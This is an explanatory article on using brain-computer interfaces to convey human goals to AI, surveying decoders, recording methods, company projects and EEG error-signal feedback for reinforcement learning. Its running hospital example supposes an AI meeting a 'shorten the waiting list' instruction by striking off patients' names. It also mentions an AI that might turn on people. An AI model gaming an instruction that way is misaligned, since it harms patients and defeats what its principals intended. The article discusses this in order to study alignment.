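# Sending a Human Goal to an AI Directly from the Brain: Whether It Could Be Done and What It Would Solve

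## What sending a goal from a brain to an AI would involve

People usually tell AI systems what to do in words. Some researchers and start-ups propose transferring goals directly from the brain instead, using a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that records brain activity and passes it to a computer. The recording would set or continually adjust the AI's internal state so that the AI works towards what the person has in mind, without the person having to put the goal into words.

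A hospital waiting list is a simple example of the problem the proposal is meant to solve. A manager who wants patients treated sooner tells an AI agent with access to the appointment system to "get the waiting list down". The AI could fill cancelled slots and open the operating theatres at weekends, but it could also just remove names from the list, because the instruction doesn't rule that out.

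Most competent assistants, human or artificial, would guess this one correctly. Other cases are harder, such as whether a patient who has missed two appointments should stay on the list, or whether forty quick operations should go ahead of three long and urgent ones. The manager may never have thought about either. The interpretation problem is the problem of working out from evidence what a person wants, including in cases the person never considered. The evidence can be words, acts or brain signals, so using a brain recording does not avoid the problem.

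BCIs come up in discussions of AI for several different reasons. In 2021 the philosopher Robert Long sorted these into enhancement, merging and aid to alignment (the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend). The pseudonymous writer niplav took up this division in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*. Enhancement means making people cleverer or quicker, perhaps so that they can keep up with machines. Merging means joining a person and an AI into one system, an idea Elon Musk has linked to his implant company Neuralink. niplav looked for a clear account of how a merger would work, found none, and split the idea according to what the human would contribute: values, thinking, or decisions about how to act. Alignment aid, a more modest aim, uses brain data to improve methods of teaching an AI about people. Sending goals belongs to alignment aid and to the kind of merging in which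 the human contributes the values.

### The chain from goal to action

For a direct transfer to work, the manager must have a goal, and some state of the manager's brain must carry it. A device has to record that state, and a decoder has to recover the goal from the recording. A decoder is a trained model that turns recorded brain activity into an estimate of words, images, movements or judgements. The estimate then has to produce the right state inside the AI, and the AI has to act on it.

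Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, provides notation for the middle of this chain. $B(t)$ is a person's brain activity over time, $B^*(t)$ is the recorded data, and $A(t)$ is everything the person observably does, including talking and typing. Voluntary actions start in the brain, so $A$ is a projection of $B$ that loses most of the detail. $B^*$ is an approximation of $B$. Direct transfer is worthwhile only if $B^*$ contains something about the goal that $A$ lacks, and Donoso hypothesizes that it does. But a poor recording can also easily miss something that the person could have said in one plain sentence.

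Part of a goal may be missing from the brain activity that a device records. The manager may have no view about patients who miss appointments, or may have one only in the sense that they would reach it if asked. A view of the second kind may leave no trace in brain activity at the time of recording. niplav also doubts that the brain separates what a person wants for its own sake from what the person wants as a means, at least in a form an AI could use.

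The recording then loses information, because every device samples only part of the brain. The sample also changes over time. *From Neurons to Conversation*, a review of speech BCIs (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2026), reports that signals from long-term implants shift as tissue grows around the electrodes and as the user's mental state and task change. The shift can be large even when the user's behaviour stays the same, so a decoder may misread the same thought a few months after it was fitted.

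Somebody has to choose what the decoder should output. Different speech decoders target movements of the tongue and lips, speech sounds, whole words or meanings. Khajehnejad and colleagues treat the target as a design choice, with no single correct answer in the brain. They add that conversational goals and context remain largely unexplored as targets. The hospital manager needs to send a goal, which the builders of speech decoders have mostly not yet tried to extract.

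The decoder also brings expectations of its own. Write $x$ for the recording and $y$ for a candidate output. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(x \mid y)\, p(y),$$

where $p(y)$ is the prior, the probability of each output before any brain signal arrives. A language model often supplies it. When the recording is weak, $p(x \mid y)$ comes out nearly the same for every candidate, and the prior settles the matter. A decoder could then report that the manager wants patients treated sooner because managers usually do, with next to no help from this manager's brain. The report would be right for most managers and wrong for exactly the unusual one whose goal was worth reading. Khajehnejad and colleagues call this the central risk of decoding at the level of words and meanings: the output is fluent and the neural evidence barely constrains it.

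Even a good estimate of the goal still has to be turned into a state of the AI. Brains and artificial networks both use patterns of activity, or representations, to stand for things, but those patterns come from different histories, and there is no ready-made way to translate between them. The AI might have a precise representation of "entries on the list" and nothing close to the manager's idea of a fair queue. Finally, the AI has to act on what it has received. A system can contain an accurate description of a person's goal and pursue something else, or pursue the right goal badly.

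Losses accumulate across the five steps. If each step preserved a given detail of the goal nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five together would preserve it about six times in ten.

### Commands, goals and coupling

People who talk about controlling AI by thought can mean at least three things, and they place very different demands on the chain.

The most modest approach is to read a single command. Edelman, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, describe a basic brain-computer interface as a system that decodes a user's mental state or intention and maps it to a device's action. Koohi Ghamsari, Ghamkhari and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Motor Imagery BCI Algorithms and Technologies*, go through the steps for a user who imagines closing a fist. The imagined movement weakens a rhythm of 8 to 12 cycles a second over the part of the brain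 that controls movement, and electrodes on the scalp pick up the change. Circuits amplify, filter and digitise the signal. Software then cuts it into short segments, measures features such as the strength of the rhythm, and assigns each segment to one of a few possible commands, which an interface passes to a wheelchair or an artificial limb. The hospital manager could pick "get the waiting list down" from a menu this way, or dictate it through a speech decoder. Either way, the AI would receive the same five words as if the manager had typed them, with the same information missing.

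A more ambitious version reads the goal behind the command. While the manager thinks about the list, the decoder estimates the outcome the manager wants, which is for treatment to come sooner without anyone being dropped. One form of this, described by niplav, makes the person part of the AI's reward function, the rule that scores outcomes during training or planning. The AI presents possible outcomes, the person's brain signals how desirable each one is, and the AI looks for ways to reach the best. The *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* describes another form, imagined by the workshop's 16 researchers and specialists. Their model would take brain recordings as input instead of text, so a recording of someone's thoughts would steer its behaviour as a written prompt does now, without the person having to rate outcomes. The write-up assumes that brain data would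 carry complex values more precisely than text, but it doesn't test this.

Coupling goes further still by keeping the AI's internal state in step with the person's brain activity as both change. As the AI works through the waiting list over several weeks, the manager might see the first results and grow uneasy about the hip replacements, and the AI's priorities would shift without a new instruction. This requires continuous brain recording for as long as the work lasts, little delay, and a correspondence between brain and machine that holds as each changes. The 2023 workshop also discussed a looser arrangement in which a person's live reactions to hypothetical actions serve as a reward signal. Such a reaction marks an action as good or bad, whereas coupling would have to convey what the person wants done instead.

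The versions can overlap, as a forecast in Bashkansky's *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (2026) illustrates. Bashkansky left OpenAI in July 2026 for Conduit, a start-up that trains thought-to-text models on non-invasive recordings. In the scenario for 2027, someone wearing a headband finds the labels on an AI agent's plots confusing, and the decoder sends the agent a written request to redo the legend. This resembles command reading because the decoder produces text, but it also goes some way towards reading goals, because the decoder inferred the request from the wearer's confusion without the wearer composing it. By 2030, in the same forecast, AI companies train their models to accept Conduit's encoded thoughts directly.

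### Reading a brain and writing to it

*Brain-computer interface* (Jain, Raveendran and colleagues, 2026) defines a BCI for clinicians as a system that measures brain activity and converts it into useful output in nearly real time, and that may also modify that activity with targeted stimuli. Sending a goal to an AI requires only reading brain activity.

Whether the link can only read from the brain or also write to it matters for safety. An AI with write access to someone's nervous system might hijack the person, niplav argues. A read-only link closes that route, though the AI could still learn about human psychology faster than before. Even with a read-only link, a decoder's output can affect the user's brain activity. Users see the output and change their mental strategy in response, and Khajehnejad and colleagues report that this changes their neural signals. Under coupling, the manager's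 brain activity would therefore partly reflect whatever the AI had just put on the screen.

### Ways of recording brain activity

Brain recording methods detect one of three physical signs of neural activity. Electric currents in active neurons produce voltages and faint magnetic fields. Active tissue also draws in more oxygen-rich blood, so changes in blood flow and oxygen are a slower, indirect sign.

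The table's figures are rough. The EEG figures come from Zhang (2026), *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases*, and the fNIRS figures from *Identifying Thematics in a Brain-Computer Interface Research*. The ranges for MEG and fMRI cover both Zhang's values and those in *AI-powered remote monitoring of brain responses to clear and incomprehensible speech*. The 3-millimetre spacing is that of an implant described in *Simultaneous speech and gesture decoding for multimodal communication in paralysis*.

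| Method | What it measures | Resolution in space | Resolution in time | Coverage | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG (electroencephalography) | Voltage at the scalp | About 10 mm | About 1 ms | Whole head | None |
| MEG (magnetoencephalography) | Magnetic fields outside the head | 2–5 mm | About 1 ms | Whole head | None; needs a shielded room |
| fMRI (functional magnetic resonance imaging) | Blood oxygen | About 1 mm | 1–3 s; response peaks 3–6 s late | Whole brain | None; needs a large scanner |
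| fNIRS (functional near-infrared spectroscopy) | Blood oxygen, by light through the skull | About 5 mm | About 1 s, plus the lag of the blood response | Outer few centimetres | None |
| Electrodes on the cortex (ECoG) | Voltage at the brain's surface | Millimetres; contacts 3 mm apart in one 253-electrode array | Milliseconds | A patch of cortex | Electrodes laid on the brain |
| Electrodes in the cortex | Firing of individual neurons | Single neurons | About 1 ms | Tiny patches; hundreds of neurons | Electrodes pushed into the tissue |

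No method in the table is good at everything, and the weaknesses make it harder to send a goal. The instructions that move the tongue and lips come from a fairly compact area, so an implant there can pick up attempted speech well. Information about meaning is spread much more widely over the cortex, as Khajehnejad and colleagues note. fMRI can cover that whole area, but the manager would have to lie in a scanner, and the signal would arrive seconds late. That might do for reading a goal once, but not for close coupling. EEG and MEG are fast enough and cover the whole head, but they blur together the activity of large populations of neurons.

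Even an electrode on the brain's surface (ECoG) averages the activity of roughly 500,000 neurons, according to an estimate that Jain and colleagues cite, although implanted sensors in general have about a hundred times the signal-to-noise ratio of scalp EEG. Functional ultrasound, a newer method that tracks blood volume, resolves details of about 0.1 mm with an effective delay of one or two seconds, but in adults it still needs a window in the skull to produce good images.

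Companies are adding electrodes to record more of the brain's billions of neurons. Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads, and Precision Neuroscience fits the same number on a film of about 1.5 square centimetres, according to *Advances in large-scale electrophysiology with high-density microelectrode arrays*. In *Capturing the Electrical Activity of all Cortical Neurons*, Kaszás, Meszéna and colleagues (2025) found that the main obstacle to recording every neuron in the cortex is the mechanics of pushing electrodes into tissue. A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex holds about 92,000 neurons and would need between 920 and 30,000 electrodes, depending on how many neurons each electrode can record separately.

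The butcher number is the number of neurons an implant destroys for each neuron it records. By one estimate, an implant in a human patient destroyed 23,040 neurons and recorded 80, which gives a butcher number of 288. Slimmer probes, which surgeons have used briefly during operations, bring the figure below 10. Recording everything would require a figure under 0.05.

For now, only people in clinical trials can get these implants. In November 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved its first pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company had worked with just over 30 participants by then and that the implant remains investigational. A healthy hospital manager could not get one and would have to use a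 cap, a headband or a scanner instead.

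## The case for direct transfer

People who want to send goals straight from the brain usually start from a complaint about language. Elon Musk made this complaint to Tim Urban, who published an essay about Neuralink on his website, Wait But Why, in 2017. Musk said that speech and typing are slow, so the brain has to compress a concept before sending it, and the listener's brain has to decompress it. Both steps lose detail, and listeners make up for some of the loss by guessing what the speaker is thinking. Musk thought two people with brain interfaces could skip all this and have "uncompressed direct conceptual communication".

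Urban explains the loss with horror films. Someone who has just seen one has a specific impression of it, but has to pick from "scary", "creepy", "chilling" and a few other words. Urban calls these words buckets, because each holds a category of similar thoughts. The listener hears only the word, and interprets it using memories of other horror films. Emotions may be even harder to convey, since ten people who say they are sad mean ten different things. Musk's example was a bouquet of flowers, which he could picture clearly but would need many words to describe even roughly.

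The case for direct transfer combines two complaints about language. Language is slow, so people who are short of time leave things out. It is also coarse, because each word covers a range of different things, and more time doesn't entirely fix that. With a much faster link that still carried words, a hospital manager could send forty pages in a second and would have no reason to stop at "get the waiting list down", but those pages would still be written in the same coarse words.

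Musk tends to stress speed. In September 2026 he told Chinese state television that anything that helps people communicate faster would improve alignment between people and machines, according to *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He admitted that today's devices fall far short of the link he has in mind. For sending goals, though, the more important claim is that an interface could carry the thought itself.

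Direct transfer would be attractive because people who describe what they want leave out whatever seems obvious. Someone describing the bouquet might not mention the length of the stems, but a picture of it would show how long they are. Instructions to an AI often go wrong over such details, and someone who could hand over the whole picture would not have to foresee which ones mattered.

But Musk was describing a link between two human brains. Urban extends the idea to people brainstorming with a computer. Ramez Naam, a novelist with a background in software, suggested to him that a person could imagine something while the computer worked out the physical constraints and gave feedback. This comes close to coupling. But even two human brains may encode the same idea differently, and Urban concedes that nobody knows how to translate brain activity on a large scale. Decoders in 2017 matched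 the firing of about a hundred neurons to simple commands, which he compares to swapping words between two dictionaries without understanding either language.

When Urban asked whether everyone would be able to know what he was thinking, Musk assured him that they wouldn't, because people would have to will a thought across, just as they have to will their mouths to speak. That is good for privacy, but it gives up some of the advantage of the bouquet, because the manager would still have to think of sending something about patients who miss appointments.

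### From a better channel to a merger

Musk also wanted a faster link because he thought that if people could only talk to an AI slowly, it would act on its own. The more separate it is, he told Urban, the more likely it is to turn on them. With enough bandwidth, it would feel like part of the user. It would relate to the cortex, where people do most of their thinking, as the cortex relates to the limbic system, which Urban associates with feelings and urges. Billions of people with these AI extensions would then decide about the future together.

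The idea made sense to Urban one night while he was rereading Musk's remarks, but the next day he tried to explain it to a friend and confused them both. He also told Musk that a computer would still think far faster than its user. Musk agreed that more bandwidth wouldn't solve every problem but called it "directionally correct".

The comparison with the limbic system is less reassuring than Musk intends, because two parts of one brain can conflict even with an excellent connection between them. Elsewhere in the essay, Urban describes the limbic system driving a person to eat a ninth sweet in a row despite opposition from the prefrontal cortex.

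Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued in his 2017 essay *The Merge* that a merger between people and AI is "probably our best-case scenario". He reasoned that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so people and AIs should form one team whose members care about each other's well-being. He thought the merger had already begun through phones and social media feeds, and that it might involve electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot. His argument doesn't concern language, and it gives little support to direct transfer in particular, since a friendship with a chatbot requires no brain recording.

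### What the companies are building

OpenAI has since come closer to the idea of sending goals. In January 2026 it invested in Merge Labs, a BCI company that Altman co-founded in a personal capacity. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) claims that technology becomes more useful each time people gain "a more direct way to express intent", and presents BCIs as the next such advance. It adds that these interfaces will benefit from AI that can "interpret intent", adapt to individuals and work reliably with "limited and noisy signals".

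Even when a person expresses an intent directly, the AI still has to work out what it was, because every channel needs some interpretation. A richer signal might need less, but the noisier the signal, the more the AI has to rely on its prior expectations. OpenAI's short announcement leaves open how much of the result would come from the user's brain.

Merge Labs raised $252 million and plans to use ultrasound, which can reach many centimetres into the brain, along with proteins that would attach to neurons and make their activity easier to detect. Mikhail Shapiro and his fellow founders described the plan in an interview for Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. The first device might sit on the membrane around the brain, and a later one outside the head. Delivering the proteins would presumably require a gene therapy, and no existing one spreads widely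 enough through the brain. Alex Blania, another founder, expects the work to take "many years". He wants the device to help people use very capable AI to become more imaginative and understand things better, which is closer to enhancement than to telling an AI what to do.

Another start-up, Aleph, also uses ultrasound and hopes for a "telepathic future". It argues in *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) that thoughts are spread all over the brain and that a thousand electrodes capture at most 0.001% of it. In June 2026 Aleph published what it believes is the most detailed image yet of the blood vessels in a living human brain, taken through the intact skull. That is progress towards doing without a window in the bone. To read thoughts, though, Aleph would also have to follow changes in blood flow as the person thinks.

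Neuralink has got further with patients, using a narrower signal. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received the company's first implant in January 2024, according to *The Merge*, Vance's profile in *LIFE* magazine. Vance describes the prospect of Arbaugh looking at a chessboard on his laptop, planning an attack and making the move with his mind. The electrodes are in his motor cortex, which controls movement, so they detect where he wants the cursor to go but not his plan of attack.

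More recently, a participant in Neuralink's VOICE trial, for people who have lost the ability to speak, mentally called up the AI agent Grok and gave it a task, according to Губайловский in *Компания Илона Маска Neuralink показала управление ИИ-агентом Grok с помощью мысли*. The trial's implant turns imagined speech into words, as Myle reports in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*, so the task presumably reached Grok as an ordinary sentence. This is a huge gain for someone who can't speak or type, but they still have to put the goal into words. Musk wants to go beyond words, and around Neuralink's tenth anniversary in June 2026 he said the company might make a first attempt at wordless communication that year, as Вильтовский notes in *Илон Маск намекнул, что Neuralink готовится к тестам «телепатии» между людьми*.

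### What a recording could add

Donoso's version of the argument is more careful about what a recording would have to add. He draws a person's observable actions $A$ and the recording $B^*$ as overlapping regions inside the person's brain activity $B$. The overlap, $A \cap B^*$, contains the actions a decoder could recover from the recording, such as the words the person is speaking.

Donoso points out that the overlap has little value by itself. With unlimited recordings and a good enough decoder, researchers could in principle reconstruct every text ever used to train an AI, but they already have those texts, and text is far cheaper to collect than brain recordings. Recording is worthwhile because of $B^* \setminus A$, the part of the recording that never shows up in behaviour.

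He hopes to find values there, among other things. Activity in the ventral striatum, a structure deep in the brain, correlates with predicting rewards. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, seems to put very different goods on a common scale of value, and its activity also reflects how confident people are in the rule they are following. The neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex tracks how much someone would pay for something. Companies currently align chatbots using people's ratings of their answers, but Donoso thinks these ratings capture only part of this.

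Some of these responses are automatic and need no intention to act, so they might reveal a preference that the manager would never have thought of sending. That would overcome the limit in Musk's account, but his assurance about privacy would no longer hold, because the manager wouldn't have chosen to reveal the preference.

Neuroscientists have found signals related to value in the brain, mostly in laboratory tasks with well-defined options, but this doesn't show that anyone could read a policy on hospital waiting lists from them. Donoso acknowledges that recordings are noisy and differ from person to person, and that it is hard to infer what someone is thinking from which region is active. He wants to improve general-purpose AI models by training them partly on brain data, and he notes that such models don't emulate any particular person's brain, whereas the hospital needs the goal of one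 particular manager.

### What the manager pictures but does not say

For direct transfer to help, this extra content has to concern the goal. One way to write the condition, with $G$ for the goal, is

$$I(G; B^* \mid A) > 0.$$

The left-hand side, the conditional mutual information, measures how much the recording reduces uncertainty about the goal for an observer who already knows everything the manager has said and done. It can be zero even when $B^* \setminus A$ contains a lot of information, because that information might all be unrelated to the goal, such as how sore the manager's back is. When it is above zero, the recording helps only if the AI can extract the extra information and use it to choose a better plan.

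Suppose the manager, while typing "get the waiting list down", pictures a woman who waited fourteen months for a new hip and can now walk to the shops again. The manager also remembers, with some distaste, a colleague who once met a target by striking off names. The typed instruction includes none of this. If the AI had it, it could tell that the manager cares more about treating patients than about the length of the list.

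A device would first have to record the picture and the distaste. Neuralink's implant in the motor cortex would probably miss both, so the manager might need an fMRI scanner. Then the decoder would have to determine whether the picture concerns the goal. The woman might be what the manager is hoping for, but she might also be a memory or someone the manager has promised to call.

The AI would also have to turn a picture of one woman into a plan for several thousand patients. The picture fits equally well with treating the longest-waiting patients first and with favouring hip replacements, people in pain, or people who live alone. It doesn't settle whether forty quick operations should go ahead of three urgent ones. The manager pictures nothing about patients who have missed two appointments, so there is nothing to record about them.

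The comparison with language also depends on how much the manager gets to say. $A$ grows whenever the AI asks a question. If it asked whether removing names would count as success, the manager would say no at once, and the AI would have learned the most important thing in the recording from one short message. Direct transfer is most likely to improve on language for things the manager can picture or feel but couldn't put into words even when asked. Neither Musk's bouquet nor Donoso's diagram shows how much of a typical goal is like that, which is an empirical question.

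### Four premises

The case for direct transfer depends on four premises, and critics of the proposal dispute different ones.

1. Language loses much of the goal. If a few sentences and a couple of follow-up questions would convey nearly all of it, an implant or a scanner would add very little.
2. Recordings contain the missing part. Researchers who see brain signals mainly as a source of correction expect to find something simpler there, such as a sign that the person has just noticed a mistake.
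3. A machine can take it over. Sceptics about interpretation reply that someone, or some decoder, must still decide what a pattern of brain activity means for cases the person never considered.
4. The machine would then act on it. Some alignment researchers regard this, rather than knowing the goal, as the hard part.

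## The case for brain signals as correction

People often recognise a mistake that they would never have thought to rule out. The hospital manager who typed "get the waiting list down" may not have imagined that an AI would do it by striking off names, but would object as soon as it happened. A more modest proposal than direct transfer uses this ability. The AI guesses the goal from what the manager says and does, acts on the guess, and changes course when a brain recording suggests that the manager has seen something wrong. The recording only has to contain the manager's reaction, not the goal itself.

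Several proposed ways of training AI rely on a person's verdict. In debate, for example, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides who won. That verdict may be only a yes or no. Robert Long suggested in 2021 that brain data could also show how the judge thinks and feels about what the AIs produced. His account of how BCIs might help with alignment drew mostly on conversations with Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher.

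Another idea was to train a model to imitate people's brain data as well as their sentences, in the hope that it would think about the sentences as people do. Alternatively, the model could receive the brain data as an input and imitate only the sentences, though Hubinger thought this would be tricky to set up. The last idea was to use brain data in value learning. Many different sets of values could explain the same words and actions, and brain data might rule some out. Long found it hard to say much more about this without a detailed account of how the brain represents value.

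In a comment, Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and neuroscience, took up the idea about approval. An AI's output might score 4 out of 10 for approval, 6 for cringiness, 1 for grossness and 7 for being funny. He argued that nobody can introspect on fifteen such scales at once, but that the reactions are all in the brain. For the manager, separate scales for "dishonest" and "slow" would make it much clearer what the AI should fix. Byrnes had no opinion on whether extra scales would help with alignment. He noted that some of the relevant structures lie deep in the brain, so skin conductance and fleeting facial expressions might be easier to use.

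Someone would also have to find out which signal meant "cringe". Long suggested calibrating the device by showing people various things and matching the recordings to what they reported feeling. He left open whether this would work better than asking people for a rating from 1 to 10.

### Turning a noticed error into a reward

Engineers have tried a simpler version with robots. When a person notices an error, their brain automatically produces a brief electrical response called an error-related potential (ErrP), which EEG can detect at the scalp. In reinforcement learning, an AI tries actions and learns to favour those that earn more reward, so engineers can take away a little reward whenever an observer's brain responds to an error.

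The idea of using EEG to correct errors is more than twenty years old. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Agent with EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) cites a 2003 demonstration in which real-time EEG monitoring improved the joint performance of people and machines. Most later experiments that combined ErrPs with reinforcement learning used navigation or simple movement. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025) tried a harder task, in which a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object from a cluttered table and carry it to a goal area.

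Kim and colleagues started with public EEG recordings of twelve people watching a robot. They kept only the slow part of the signal, between 1 and 20 cycles a second, and cut it into short segments, each covering the moments after a person saw what the robot had done. They used labelled segments to train a decoder, a small neural network, to distinguish errors from correct actions. For each of the twelve people, they trained a decoder on the other eleven and tested it on the person left out.

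Given a new segment, the decoder outputs $p_t$, the probability that the person saw the action at time $t$ as an error. Two formulas turn this into a reward:

$$r_{\text{hf}}(t) = 0.5 - p_t, \qquad r_{\text{total}}(t) = r_{\text{env}}(t) + \alpha\, r_{\text{hf}}(t).$$

Here $r_{\text{env}}$ is the reward from the simulation, which the arm earned only by completing the task and lost by hitting things. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the human feedback, $r_{\text{hf}}$, counts. When the decoder rates error and no error as equally likely, $p_t$ is 0.5 and the brain signal adds nothing. When the decoder gives a 90% probability of an error and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the arm loses 0.12 in reward.

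Kim and colleagues trained the arm with no brain feedback and then with five different weights.

| Weight of brain feedback ($\alpha$) | Success rate | Path efficiency | Mean collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 0.64 ± 0.24 | 2.54 ± 9.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 0.65 ± 0.24 | 2.98 ± 9.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 0.71 ± 0.24 | 3.74 ± 15.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 0.69 ± 0.24 | 2.41 ± 9.03 |
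| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 0.77 ± 0.25 | 3.40 ± 15.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 0.73 ± 0.27 | 1.86 ± 15.17 |

Giving brain feedback a moderate weight raised the success rate from 0.22 to 0.37, but too high a weight lowered it to 0.14. Kim and colleagues think that a high weight amplified the noise in the signal and made the arm overcautious. At the highest weight, the arm had the fewest collisions but seldom finished the job. An AI that lost reward every time the manager winced might similarly learn to avoid working on the waiting list.

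The standard deviation of 0.45 is very large. For numbers between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.37, the largest possible is about 0.48, so this spread suggests that most evaluations ended in nearly complete success or failure. A few lucky runs could change the average a lot. Kim and colleagues also picked the weight of 0.3 because it did best in this comparison, and choosing a weight this way tends to overstate how well it works. They then ran that weight five times with each of the twelve decoders, and the arm learned faster than without feedback in nearly every case.

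*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025), a master's thesis, reports a larger effect from the same kind of set-up. In the last third of training, the arm never succeeded without brain feedback, succeeded 39% of the time with it, and succeeded 54% of the time with a detailed, hand-designed reward. Most of the decoders were 70% to 90% accurate. The best weight on brain feedback was 0.7, the highest that Kim tried, whereas a weight of 0.5 did harm in the other experiment. A designer would therefore have to tune the weight for each task, which requires a way to measure success that doesn't depend on the brain signal.

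The simulation supplied that measure in both cases. It already rewarded the arm for delivering the object, so the brain feedback helped the arm learn that goal but didn't reveal a new one. The twelve participants had also never seen the simulated arm. Kim and colleagues replayed recordings of the participants' reactions to a different robot, and they don't explain how they matched each reaction to the simulated arm's actions. If the simulation determined which actions deserved an error response, it supplied knowledge that would have to come from a real observer.

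Repeating the training with shuffled brain recordings would be a useful check. If the shuffled recordings helped the arm just as much, the benefit would have come from something other than the observers' judgement. *Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) uses a check of this kind for robots that combine EEG with other sensors. It tests whether adding EEG improves a prediction and, separately, whether the improvement comes from the EEG recorded at that moment.

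### Telling a wrong goal from a wrong method

An ErrP shows that someone noticed an error, but not what the error was. If the manager winces when the AI moves an appointment, the AI may have been trying to treat people sooner but done it clumsily, or it may have been pursuing the wrong goal. To distinguish the two, researchers at KAIST in South Korea and Microsoft Research Asia developed a method called Neural Value Alignment, which they published in *IEEE Transactions on Cybernetics* in August 2026.

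KAIST explains the problem using a cup as an example. Someone who picks up a cup may want to drink from it or hand it to someone else, and someone who is thirsty could reach for the cup, pick up a bottle or ask another person for a drink. So neither the action nor the goal determines the other.

The method relies on two signals from theories of how people learn. A reward prediction error (RPE) arises when an outcome is better or worse than expected, and a state prediction error (SPE) when something unexpected happens, whether it is good or bad. Textbook versions of the two are

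$$\delta_{\text{RPE}} = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s), \qquad \delta_{\text{SPE}} = 1 - P(s' \mid s, a).$$

Here $r$ is the reward received, $V(s)$ is how much reward the person expects from situation $s$ onwards, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability the person gave to ending up in situation $s'$ after action $a$. In Neural Value Alignment, an RPE means the AI has misunderstood the person's goal, and an SPE means it has the right goal but is pursuing it in a way the person didn't expect.

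The team recorded EEG from people as they watched an AI perform tasks. Their brains responded differently when the AI had the wrong goal than when it used the wrong method, and differently again when it got both wrong. The team then trained a deep-learning decoder to recognise these responses from the EEG alone. When the decoder detects an SPE, the response to a wrong method, the AI keeps its goal and changes its approach. When it detects an RPE, the response to a wrong goal, the AI goes back to working out what the person wants.

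Suppose the hospital's AI offers patients operations on Sundays when the manager expected it to fill cancelled slots first. An SPE from the manager's brain would lead the AI to try another way of treating people sooner. If the AI instead removed names from the waiting list, an RPE would lead it to question whether the manager really wanted a shorter list.

The brain responses came from real people, but KAIST reports the faster adaptation only from simulations. When a person's goal suddenly changed in these simulations, an AI that used both signals adjusted more quickly than one that used a single signal or watched only the person's behaviour. It also coped better when some of the feedback was missing. These results support the logic of the method, but they don't show that a person wearing an EEG cap could steer an AI this way for several hours of work. KAIST's announcement doesn't give the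 number of participants or the decoder's accuracy, and the method's practical value depends heavily on how often the decoder confuses the two errors.

KAIST's laboratory began the project with Microsoft Research Asia in June 2023, and in 2024 KAIST researchers Xin Xu and Sang Wan Lee published a conference paper on decoding prediction errors for robots. Dongsheng Li, one of the Microsoft researchers, told 김 (2026), in *MS연구소 "사람과 협력하는 AI 개발…뇌과학·사회과학서 답 찾아"*, that EEG is fairly good at detecting seizures and stages of sleep, but that guessing which letter someone is imagining still works only a little better than chance. His team therefore combines the BCI with an AI that learns to work with people, so that the work can progress even when the BCI misreads them.

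A more basic difficulty is that the manager can be surprised without disapproving. An AI that found a much better method than the manager had in mind would also produce an SPE, and if it treated every SPE as a fault, it would stick to methods the manager would have thought of. An RPE is ambiguous as well. The manager might be disappointed because the AI has the wrong goal, or because the AI has just discovered that two surgeons are leaving.

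A reaction also has to work on the guesses the AI already has. Suppose it gives a 70% probability to "the manager wants a shorter list" and 30% to "the manager wants earlier treatment". It proposes removing names, and the decoder reports a wrong goal. If such a report would come up 20% of the time under the first goal and 80% under the second, the probability of the first becomes

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.2}{0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.8} \approx 0.37.$$

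One fairly unreliable reaction was enough to reverse the AI's judgment about the goal, but this worked because "earlier treatment" was already among the candidates. If it hadn't been, the reaction would only have shown that some other goal was needed. A decoder that reports one of four results (no error, wrong method, wrong goal or both) supplies at most two bits of information per reaction. Picking one goal out of a thousand equally likely ones takes about ten bits, so the AI would need at least five perfectly decoded reactions to identify a goal that the manager could convey by saying "don't remove anyone".

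### When most alarms are false

Decoders will make mistakes, and how much these matter depends on how often the AI does. Suppose a decoder catches 80% of the errors the manager notices and correctly stays quiet for 80% of the actions that are fine. If the manager sees errors in 10% of the AI's actions, the probability that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.31.$$

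In a thousand actions, the decoder would raise 80 real alarms and 180 false ones. An AI that undid its work after every alarm would usually undo something the manager was happy with.

As the AI makes fewer errors, a smaller share of the alarms are real. If only 1% of its actions were errors, about 4% of the alarms would be real. The decoder would have to improve along with the AI for the alarms to stay useful. Waiting for more evidence would help, since two independent alarms about the same action would raise the probability that it was an error from 31% to 64%. But two readings from one person are rarely independent. Someone who is tired or distracted by a noise may set off several false alarms in a row.

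An accuracy of 80% may also be optimistic. *Brain Responses During Robot-Error Observation* describes experiments in which people watched robots try to grab a ball. For most participants, a decoder could distinguish the robot's successes from its failures using EEG, but often with accuracy only slightly above chance. Kumar, Mitra and colleagues (2026) add in *Characterizing Expectation Mismatch in a Brain-Controlled Upper-Body Rehabilitation Exoskeleton* that fitting a decoder to each person takes time and is often impractical.

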